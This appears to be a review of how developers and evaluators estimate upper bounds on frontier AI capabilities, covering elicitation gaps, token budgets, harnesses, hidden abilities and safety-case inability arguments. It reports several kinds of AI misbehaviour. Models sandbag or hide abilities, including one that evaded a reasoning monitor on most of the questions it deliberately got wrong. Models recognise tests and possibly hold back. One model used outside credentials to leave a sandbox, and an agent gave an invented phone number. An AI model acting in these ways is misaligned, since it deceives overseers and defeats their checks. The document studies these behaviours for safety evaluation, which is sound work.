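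METR raised a similar worry after examining GPT-5.6 Sol. It said that it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer signs of bad behaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to distinguish better behaviour from better concealment, and an ordinary test before release doesn't give them that access. The worry is reasonable, but it makes behavioural evidence nearly useless by itself, because even good behaviour may be a bad sign.

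AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports signs from the institute's tests of unreleased models that several of the properties monitors depend on are weakening. Monitors commonly read the text in which an agent plans its actions, and Apollo's counts of awareness also came from what models wrote as they reasoned. If that text becomes a poorer guide to what models are doing, evaluators will find it harder to detect sandbagging by reading it.

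Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. It has been making its tests more realistic, for example by basing scenarios on real internal records, but accepts that its measures of test awareness are imperfect.

### From planted abilities to real ones

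Nobody knows whether an ability that researchers hid on purpose is easier or harder to recover than one that a model came to hide during training. Greenblatt and colleagues looked for evidence by locking some very small models from the start of training and others only afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the number was still small. The researchers also trained their main locked models specifically to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to recover than it would be in a real case.

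Planted hiding may be easier to undo than real hiding but harder to detect. Cedar and Oak had been trained directly to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it. Taylor and colleagues think a model that hadn't been trained this way might have to work out when and how to hold back, and that this reasoning could reveal the hiding. A model with a reason to hold back might also resist attempts to undo the hiding, which a simple password lock does not.

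In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that many earlier experiments are uninformative for a simpler reason. If a few rounds of questions can unlock a model, the ability was poorly hidden, and recovering it doesn't show that a method is strong. If the training that hid an ability also destroyed it, no method could recover it, so failure isn't evidence against the method. They built a model that withholds security flaws it finds in code, and checked that its private reasoning still identified them. The model kept withholding the flaws under all the prompting they tried and some further training. Abilities can therefore be hidden much more securely than the 2024 results suggest, and methods that passed the early trials need to be retested.

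Kaur's calculation shows how a method's record affects what an evaluator can conclude when the method fails. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on a demonstration and the model's score doesn't rise. If the score never rises when nothing is hidden, this result multiplies the odds of a hidden ability by 1 − q₁, where q₁ is the method's chance of recovering one that exists. Taylor and colleagues' method worked on both locked models in the main game. A method that works only 22% of the time would succeed twice in a row about 5% of the time (0.22²), so q₁ could be as low as 0.22. A failure would then leave 78% of the original odds. Putting q₁ above 0.95 by the same standard would take about 59 successes in a row, and a failure would then cut the odds by a factor of at least 20.

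Even then, the figure would hold only for models like the 59. Applying it to a new commercial model assumes that any ability the model might be hiding would be at least as easy to recover. Researchers can test that assumption with more planted models only if they vary how they hide the ability, and they can't be sure they have included the way a commercial model would hide one.

Finding one hidden ability also doesn't show that it was the only one. Training Oak on general reasoning questions, for example, raised its score on those questions by seven points but didn't improve its score on the security puzzles, where it was still hiding an ability. Cedar, which hid its abilities broadly, improved on most tests after training on almost any of them, so an evaluator who had studied only Cedar would have expected one round of training to be enough to recover a system's hidden abilities. Even recovering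 every ability that experimenters hid on purpose is only evidence about how well the method works, and doesn't show how many other abilities a system may be hiding.

She would do better to train separately on every kind of task for which she wants an upper limit. This is practical for multiple-choice questions and short programs, but much harder for open-ended research, where there may be no expert who can write a good demonstration or reliably recognise one.

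## Repeated measurement: how scores change with more computing and better tools

A model that isn't deliberately underperforming may still score below its best because a test stopped it too early or gave it poor tools. Evaluators can measure part of this shortfall, called the elicitation gap, by testing the same model again with a larger token budget or a better harness. A ten-point rise means the first test understated the model's best score by at least ten points. The gap may still be large if the score doesn't rise, because the evaluators may not have changed what was limiting it.

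### Larger budgets at AISI

In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Raising a model's budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved its performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. For a model that averaged ten steps, a 59% gain would mean about six more.

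The same study also compared different models at a single budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps on the company network, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8. The best single run reached 22 steps. On the industrial network, the newest models averaged fewer than 1.5 of the seven steps. Within months, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed both networks, but it was a different model, so its success doesn't show that the earlier models could have done more.

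AISI and the security company Irregular also tested models on shorter cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not solve those tasks, although the average run at the higher limit cost only about $10. The tests covered only cybersecurity, and AISI could not say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the harness. It also had too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

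A larger study in the summer tested whether the pattern held elsewhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. In half of the attempts, the harness told the model whether each answer was right. The harness also used *compaction*, which replaces earlier work with a summary so that a long run can continue, and it let models submit revised answers. The table shows how much each model gained, on average, between the budget that published tests typically use and the largest one in the study:

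| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computing tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
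| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their typical budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that these scores rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

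AISI also recalculated time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks, using a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. A trend line fitted to the leading models rose from about two hours to 14 hours at the same budgets. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the smaller budget had made progress between models look slower than it was.

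Small token budgets lower scores most on long tasks. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks that at least one agent had solved, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model completed the 32-step network with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every attempt would have failed in a test capped at 2.5 million.

A large budget can cause the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. METR (2026) quotes an AISI post saying that, without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate time horizons. This suggests that estimates at 50 million tokens rest on relatively few failures.

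### Reading a budget curve

A budget curve plots a model's score against the tokens it has used, usually with tokens on a logarithmic scale. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and on the shorter cybersecurity tasks, all ten were still improving at 50 million.

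A flat curve suggests a limit for the harness that the testers used. On HealthBench, the scores of all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also split a single run's budget of 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts, and counted a task as passed if any attempt scored above a set level. The pass rate rose from 50% to 78%. The models could therefore give better answers than a single long run had produced, though a user would need some way to recognise the best one. On FrontierMath, however, three of the newer models did worse when the tokens were divided.

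Testers often draw the curve by running a model once with a large budget and noting when it succeeded, which takes less computing than a separate run at every budget. METR points out that the two methods agree only if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it is given. A person with a day to finish a job works differently from one with a week, and similarly, the early part of a long run may understate what a model would do if it were told at the start that its budget was small.

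Evidence on whether the curves eventually flatten is mixed. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds a plateau for models from every release period it examined. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 tokens to 100 million and found that all four kept improving, but beyond some point each tenfold increase in tokens helped less. The analyses may simply cover different tasks and ranges, and a gain that keeps shrinking can be hard to tell from a plateau.

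*When Agents Slow Down* compares long runs with making many independent attempts and keeping the best. If one agent makes ten times as many attempts as an identical agent, its best result will be the better of the two ten times out of eleven. A tenfold increase in attempts is therefore worth 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, regardless of the starting number. At large budgets, the long runs gained less than this per tenfold increase in budget. An evaluator trying to find a model's best performance should therefore divide a very large budget among several runs, provided that each is long enough to make progress.

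### Extending the curve beyond the test

AISI found that success on its cybersecurity tasks rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled, which gives a straight line when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic scale. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues trace this line to the individual tasks. A model's chance of solving a given task stays low up to a certain budget, then rises over a fairly narrow range. If those ranges are spread evenly across the logarithmic scale, each doubling brings a few more tasks within reach, and the average rises steadily. The line can continue only while harder tasks remain that the model could solve with more tokens.

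Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 20% of tasks with 1 million tokens, 35% with 10 million and 50% with 100 million. A straight line through these points is

success rate = 20% + 15% × log₁₀(tokens / 1 million)

The table compares it with two other curves that pass through or near the same points. In the third column, the odds of success double with every tenfold increase in tokens. In the last column, the success rate levels off at 60%, perhaps because the remaining tasks are broken or too hard for the model.

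| Tokens | Straight line | Doubling odds | Levelling off at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 million | 35% | 33% | 37% |
| 100 million | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 65% | 67% | 56% |
| 10 billion | 80% | 80% | 59% |
| 1 trillion | 110% | 94% | 60% |

A success rate of 110% is impossible. The straight line reaches 100% at about 215 billion tokens, so it must fail by then, and it could fail much sooner. The curve with doubling odds never passes 100%, but it is right only if the model would eventually solve every task. With 100 tasks, the sampling error at 10 million tokens would be about five points, which is too large to distinguish the three curves.

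The curves still roughly agree one step beyond the data, where they predict between 56% and 67%. An evaluator could reasonably use them to estimate how well the model would do with 1 billion tokens, leaving a margin for error. The same data would not support a claim about the best the model could do with any number of tokens.

Tests with low token limits can also help compare models. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models, although the full evaluation allowed 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and an upper limit depends on those tasks.

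### Better tools

A larger token budget is of little use to a model that cannot keep track of its work. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 did better on its own simulated networks with compaction than without it. An evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model, even with a large budget. OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible harness for claims about what a model can do, and a shared harness for comparing models. A harness chosen for fair comparison may therefore be unsuitable for finding a model's upper limit.

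The gain from a better harness varies widely. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) reports results on PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can improve other models through further training. A new harness raised the average score of GLM-5.2 from 30.3 to 37.2 and that of Claude Opus 4.8 from 35.7 to 42.3. GLM-5.2 therefore scored higher with the new harness than Opus 4.8 did with the default one.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found much less room for improvement in machine-learning competitions. They kept the model, hardware and time fixed while changing the harness. Letting the model read files and run code directly produced by far the largest gain. After that, nothing they added made a significant improvement, and a single session with a few simple tools matched or beat four elaborate harnesses with every leading model they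 tried. When three agents worked in parallel and could send each other messages, the share of runs that earned a medal fell from 56% to 33%, so a complicated harness can also make a model seem less capable than it is.

This is good evidence that strong models need little more than basic tools in these competitions, at least compared with the harnesses people have built so far. A better harness might still raise their scores. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote harnesses for the weaker GPT-5.4-mini, which then did far better on a set of 3,900 questions. The harnesses corrected partly different mistakes, so no single one brought out everything the model could do.

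A harness may also add an ability that the model does not have alone. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested this by training models to do without a harness what another model did with one. Models of the same size never caught up, while larger models and those that wrote out more of their reasoning came closer. The paper's explanation is that a harness that carries out a search can do computations that a model writing only a few steps cannot. This explanation relies on an unproved assumption similar to those behind the limits on a single pass. Whether the harness revealed the ability or supplied it matters for claims about the model alone, but matters little for claims about what outsiders could do with the model.

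### Improving a model after its main training

Early studies compared gains from better tools with gains from further training. METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. Before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, the model succeeded on about 5%. After OpenAI's further training, it succeeded on 30%. METR's tools, prompts and method of choosing between actions raised this to 38%, but this last gain was not statistically significant.

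METR took this as tentative evidence that outsiders would struggle to improve a well-trained model dramatically, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. Its agents levelled off by 500,000 tokens, but that plateau was specific to the models and tools of the time. By 2026, newer models with better harnesses were still improving at a hundred times that budget.

METR's guidelines for elicitation suggest looking at why each attempt failed. If the harness cut off the instructions or the model refused, the failure is "spurious", and the evaluator should fix the cause or count the attempt as a success. If the model misunderstood a difficult technical idea, and efforts to improve the model on practice tasks didn't help, the attempt still counts as a failure. This gives a more believable upper estimate than a raw score, but METR described the categories as informed guesses it had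 not tested. It also warned that the effect of clever prompts and tools is hard to bound in advance.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts different improvements on a common scale. Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computing C and then give it a new tool. If the model would have needed C′ to reach the same score without the tool, the tool's *compute-equivalent gain* is C′/C. In one case, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computing, so the gain was more than 20.

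Most of the surveyed improvements raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But the survey took its figures from other researchers' experiments, and the figures often applied to one kind of task. Many were only lower bounds, as in the GPT-3 case, where the improved model beat a larger one by an unknown margin.

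The gain from a better method may not be the same for small and large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which concerns methods for the main training, therefore lets the gain vary with the amount of computing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements after the main training add a gain of about threefold per year. If that rate held for an existing model, the gain would be about ninefold after two years. An upper estimate that allows for later improvements needs a safety margin and a date after which evaluators should repeat the test.

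### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate what a malicious user could achieve by training them further. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, 2025). The result was still weaker than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability.

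The argument relies on the specially trained model being weaker than o3 and on o3 being below the danger level. An error in either claim would undermine the conclusion. OpenAI's best attempt at training also gives only a lower bound on what training could achieve, so the study supports an upper estimate only if malicious users would be unlikely to do much better.

METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR judged that the company had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. But the review covered only attackers with limited resources, which left out, for example, a biology company that retrains the model extensively and releases its own version. OpenAI also had not published its criteria for rating a model "High", so outsiders could not check how far below that level o3 or gpt-oss was.

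### Aiming for the best achievable result

Benchmarks with hundreds of tasks are too expensive to run if each task gets a very large budget and close human attention. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that it takes many tasks to measure an agent's average performance, but not to find the best it can do. The paper proposes giving agents a few long, realistic tasks, letting people remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and then studying the records closely.

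In the first trial, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of its login details. The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went to building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest to checking whether Apple had replied.

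The records showed that the agent had given Apple an invented phone number and that the app's sound switch did nothing, neither of which was apparent from the final result. The trial showed that the agent could get an app published with a little help, but not that it could produce a polished one, so whether it succeeded depends on what it was meant to test.

A success in such trials gives a lower bound on what agents can achieve, although Kapoor and colleagues describe the trials as a way to find the "upper bound". This lower bound is probably higher than one from a cheap benchmark. A success is also weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed.

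A failure in such a trial could be better evidence of a limit than a failed benchmark task, because people would already have dealt with obstacles such as crashes and blocked logins. But it would still be one failure, with one harness and one budget. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting costs and publishing the full records, which would help others judge whether the agent was stuck or had only run out of money.

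## Case documents: how developers and evaluators argue that a system falls below a danger level

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide what safeguards it needs, which depends partly on whether the model could do certain dangerous things. This decision requires an upper bound on the model's abilities, but success on a test establishes only a lower bound. An *inability argument* is a structured argument that a system cannot do a specified harmful thing. It can form part of a *safety case*, a document that gives the reasons and evidence for thinking a system safe enough for a particular use.

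### From a harm to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Arthur Goemans and colleagues (2024), sets out an inability argument about cyberattacks. The main claim is that a model has no abilities that create an unacceptable risk of such attacks. To support it, the developer lists the ways the model could contribute to serious harm. For each one, they choose *proxy tasks*, which stand in for part of the real attack, decide how to run them and report the results. Each claim needs its own argument and evidence, so critics can point to the exact step they reject.

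Suppose a developer fears that an amateur could use its model to shut down a city's water supply. Nobody can test that on a real city. The developer might reason that an attacker would have to get from an office computer to the machines that control the pumps, and then build a practice network to see whether the model can cross it. If the practice network is easier than any real one and the model can't cross it, the model can't cross a real one either. Aristotle reasoned the same way that someone who cannot walk a thousand stades cannot walk farther.

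A model's failure on a proxy task supports a safety argument only if the attack requires the step that the task represents. An attacker who persuades an engineer to reveal a password may not need to cross the network. If the model crosses the practice network, the developer can no longer make this argument, but the result doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because a real network may be much harder to cross.

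The developer also has to show that the testers brought out the model's best performance, and then add a *safety margin* to allow for whatever the testers missed. Most of the dispute about inability arguments concerns these two steps.

### What evaluators mean by a bound

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept that a success sets a lower bound on a model's abilities but deny that evaluations can set an upper bound, mainly because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out the best a model can do. In one test of exploiting a common kind of programming flaw, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases. With a new harness from the Naptime project, the same model succeeded in 71% of cases with one attempt and in all cases with several. Few evaluators would have added a safety margin large enough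 to cover that gain.

They also point out that a model can learn from material in its prompt while it works. A model that narrowly fails the test for each component skill might therefore learn enough during the task to complete it.

Barnett and Thiergart made an exception for misuse by people, where evaluators need to consider only what people could get out of the model. If the evaluators are better at this than any attacker, their failure is good evidence that attackers would fail too. The evaluators may have versions of the model that don't refuse requests, and they can train it further. But these advantages last only while nobody steals the weights, and a government might have more skill and money than the evaluators. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluations could meet this standard in principle but that those of 2024 did not.

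They make no such exception for a model that pursues harmful aims of its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester knew how to draw out.

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer works out conditions under which elicitation would give an upper bound. Clymer defines a capability as a number that a model's score on some measure of risk will not exceed in a particular deployment (a setting in which people use the model). The measure might be the number of backdoors (hidden weaknesses) that the model inserts into a company's code each month.

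A testing team must be at least as able as the model's users for its results to bound what those users could do with the model. Clymer imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists, and they can also read about better methods when outsiders publish them.

The deployment must also stay fixed. No team can test every improvement that researchers might make to an openly released model over the following years. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can instead divide its use into short periods and repeat the tests as tools improve.

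Developers need a separate argument that the model is not doing worse in the test than it would in later use. A model's reluctance to do harm will probably show on many tasks, so ordinary training to be helpful should remove it. Sandbagging may be much more selective. If a developer trains the model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five, a poor score on one test task might mean only that the model sandbagged on that one task.

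Even good human demonstrations may not bring out a model's best performance. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. An agent trained to copy people might therefore do worse than one that works in its own way.

Clymer thought that the models of the time were not capable of such selective sandbagging, which would have let developers skip the extra training. This is now harder to assume. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a set of dangerous-knowledge questions and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught it on fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Because the model was following instructions, this is evidence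 that it can sandbag covertly, but not that it chooses to.

Another approach is to forecast a system's abilities rather than guarantee a limit on them. Evaluators would record how much effort they had put into elicitation and how far scores had risen, then estimate what ten or a hundred times the effort might achieve. If the upper end of their 95% range crossed an agreed level, they would treat the model as dangerous. Comparing old forecasts with what users later achieved would show how much to trust new ones. But nobody has a good measure of elicitation effort. Users have often found ways around a new model's refusals within days of release, even though the developer's testers had looked for them.

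Much of this disagreement is about what "bound" means. Barnett and Thiergart mean a limit on what the model could do with any tool, training or method anyone might later devise. Clymer means a limit on what will happen in one setting over one period, and the forecasters mean a level the model probably won't exceed. All of them could agree that the contractors' failure is evidence about lone amateurs this year but only weak evidence about a government laboratory in five years.

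They also disagree about matters of fact. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that evaluations were missing important abilities or routes to harm, whereas Clymer considers it fairly straightforward to compare the skills of testers and attackers. For a model acting by itself, Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone knows even in principle how to detect every dangerous ability, while Clymer treats how well training brings out abilities as a messy empirical question. In the experiments with planted abilities, training often but not always recovered what researchers had hidden. This partly supports Clymer, but none of the experiments involved an ability beyond human experts.

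### A worked argument

The following example uses invented numbers. A developer has 200 proxy tasks for the attack on the water supply. Experts agree that a model which solves fewer than 60% of them could not help an amateur carry it out. With 10 million tokens per task, the model solves 60 of the 200. The developer then adds an allowance for each thing that might make the true figure higher:

| Step | Points added | Running total |
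|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 30 | 30% |
| Sampling error, to the upper end of the 95% interval | 6 | 36% |
| Larger budgets: 5 points per tenfold increase, for attackers who spend 100 times as much | 10 | 46% |
| Better tools: the largest gain a new harness gave earlier models | 8 | 54% |

The upper estimate of 54% is six points below the danger threshold, so the developer concludes that the model is safe enough in this respect. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

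| Assumption | What might be true instead | New upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The test has 200 tasks | It has 50, with the same score | 61% |
| Each tenfold increase in budget adds 5 points | It adds 9 | 62% |
| Better tools add at most 8 points | They add 20 | 66% |
| Gains from tools and budgets simply add up | Better tools double the gain from each tenfold increase | 64% |
| The model tried its best | It was hiding 20 points | 74% |

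Any one of these changes overturns the conclusion. So would a threshold of 50%, even if every other number were right.

The developer can check some of these assumptions much more easily than others. Writing more tasks reduces the sampling error, and running the model with a larger budget tests the 5-point figure directly. The allowance for tools depends on harnesses that nobody has built yet, and earlier gains may not predict the next one well. A gain as large as GPT-4 Turbo's, from 5% to 71%, would take this model from 30% to 96%. The assumption of full effort has no allowance. To justify one, the developer would need evidence that its training methods recover hidden abilities from similar models.

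Treating each allowance as exact also hides some of the risk. Suppose the developer's best guesses stay the same, but with a standard deviation of 4 points for the budget gain, 6 for the tools and 3.2 for the sampling error. The best guess for an attacker's score is then 30 + 10 + 8, or 48%. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the combined standard deviation is

√(4² + 6² + 3.2²) ≈ 7.9 points

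The chance that the true figure exceeds 60% is about 6%. A developer that has promised to add safeguards whenever this chance exceeds 5% would have to add them, even though the model is below the threshold by the simple sum.

### When a developer cannot rule out a danger level

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards that its policy reserved for models able to give substantial help to people trying to make biological or similar weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 had reached this level, but it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models, so it added the safeguards as a precaution. This approach reverses the burden of proof, because the developer adds safeguards unless it has a convincing upper bound below the danger level.

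OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

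On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical level. This conclusion rests mainly on successful attacks. In one test, Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser. Experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

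The security company Irregular also tested Astra and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, according to OpenAI's system card. Irregular tested without internet access, whereas OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. The targets may also have differed in difficulty. Without OpenAI's own tests, Irregular's null result could have been read as an upper bound on Astra's abilities. Deciding whether Astra met OpenAI's definition still required judgement, because the definition refers to "many" systems and Astra's successes in OpenAI's tests covered only a browser and an operating system.

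For the previous model, OpenAI did base its conclusion on a null result. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical because, in testing, the model could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without help. This conclusion may well have been correct, but a better harness or a larger budget could overturn it.

### Cut-offs, comparisons and trends

OpenAI's biology tests for Astra come closer to the template. The Critical level here includes helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. OpenAI chose four proxy tests of biological design and compared Astra's results with a cut-off for each. Where it also tested a version trained not to refuse, the table shows the better result:

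| Proxy test | Astra's result | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how well variants of a gene-therapy virus package | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which animal receptors let bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting mutations in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra scored below all four cut-offs, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. In the same part of the card, the company warns that its tests give only a lower bound on the model's abilities, but it compares the scores with the cut-offs without adding a safety margin.

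The argument therefore depends heavily on expert judgement. OpenAI says the cut-offs for the last three tests were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. If the experts put the cut-offs well below the real danger level, the cut-offs already include a margin. But if they were guessing at the danger level itself, Astra's score of 0.528 on the first test is uncomfortably close to it. The tests also cover only biological design, one of five bottlenecks that OpenAI has identified. That could be enough for an inability argument, but only if making a new weapon requires getting past that bottleneck.

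OpenAI makes an allowance for refusals. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, used for the lower "High" level, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% cut-off. Counting every full or partial refusal as correct raised the score to 90%. OpenAI calls such figures a "conservative upper bound". They account for failures caused by refusals, but not for questions that the model answered wrongly and could have got right with better tools or more effort.

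A low score can be weak evidence of low ability. Astra scored 0% on a test that asked which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Each question had exactly one correct answer, so picking one protein at random should score about 20%. Astra wasn't told how many were correct, and its zero may reflect its approach to answering more than its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI has retired this test.

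Anthropic has recently relied more on experts and comparisons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, it judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of its second biological threshold, CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Three weeks later, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic argued that the new model also fell short because it shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. If Anthropic misjudged how much those weaknesses matter, the mistake would affect both conclusions.

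Anthropic asked teams of experts to work on difficult biological problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have crossed it.

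Anthropic relies more on trends when it assesses AI research. For Mythos 5.1, it argued that the model was well below the company's human researchers and that progress was in line with past trends. For Opus 5.5, it added that its internal measures showed AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's similar conclusion for Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability.

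Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The next day, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. If a danger level also covers what the developer expects to happen next, an upper estimate based on present measurements can therefore become outdated almost immediately.

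Conflicting test results can be hard to interpret, as with OpenAI's newest models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI now places GPT-6.2 Astra at the High level for AI self-improvement, which GPT-6 Astra had not reached two months earlier. In biology, some of the new model's scores fell slightly. One outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, another found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. That would explain the mixed results, and OpenAI did find more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, but the groups may also have disagreed because they used different tests.

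### When inability is only part of the case

As models improve, developers can rely less on the argument that the models are incapable of causing harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight main claims to argue that the risk from misaligned models is low. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the report lists the possibility that this is wrong as a limitation. Other claims concern how the models tend to behave and whether safeguards would prevent harm. Such a case might still hold if a hidden ability were discovered, provided the other claims don't depend on the same tests.

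A model's behaviour in tests may not show what it can do or how it will behave in real use. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain the model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The drop suggests that the newer, stronger model is less inclined to get out, at least in tests. It almost certainly doesn't mean that the model is less able to. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

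### Whether the reports support their conclusions

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that companies published strong scores in biology and cybersecurity, then concluded that their models were safe without explaining why the scores implied this. He also argued that the companies gave outsiders too little information to judge how well they had elicited the models' abilities.

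OpenAI's biology results for Astra partly address this complaint, because readers can see each test, score and cut-off and judge them. Mowshowitz's question about CB-2 shows that the problem remains at Anthropic. Companies can legitimately withhold some details, since a full account of a dangerous test could help an attacker, but this justifies withholding the test's contents more than the score that would count as a danger sign.

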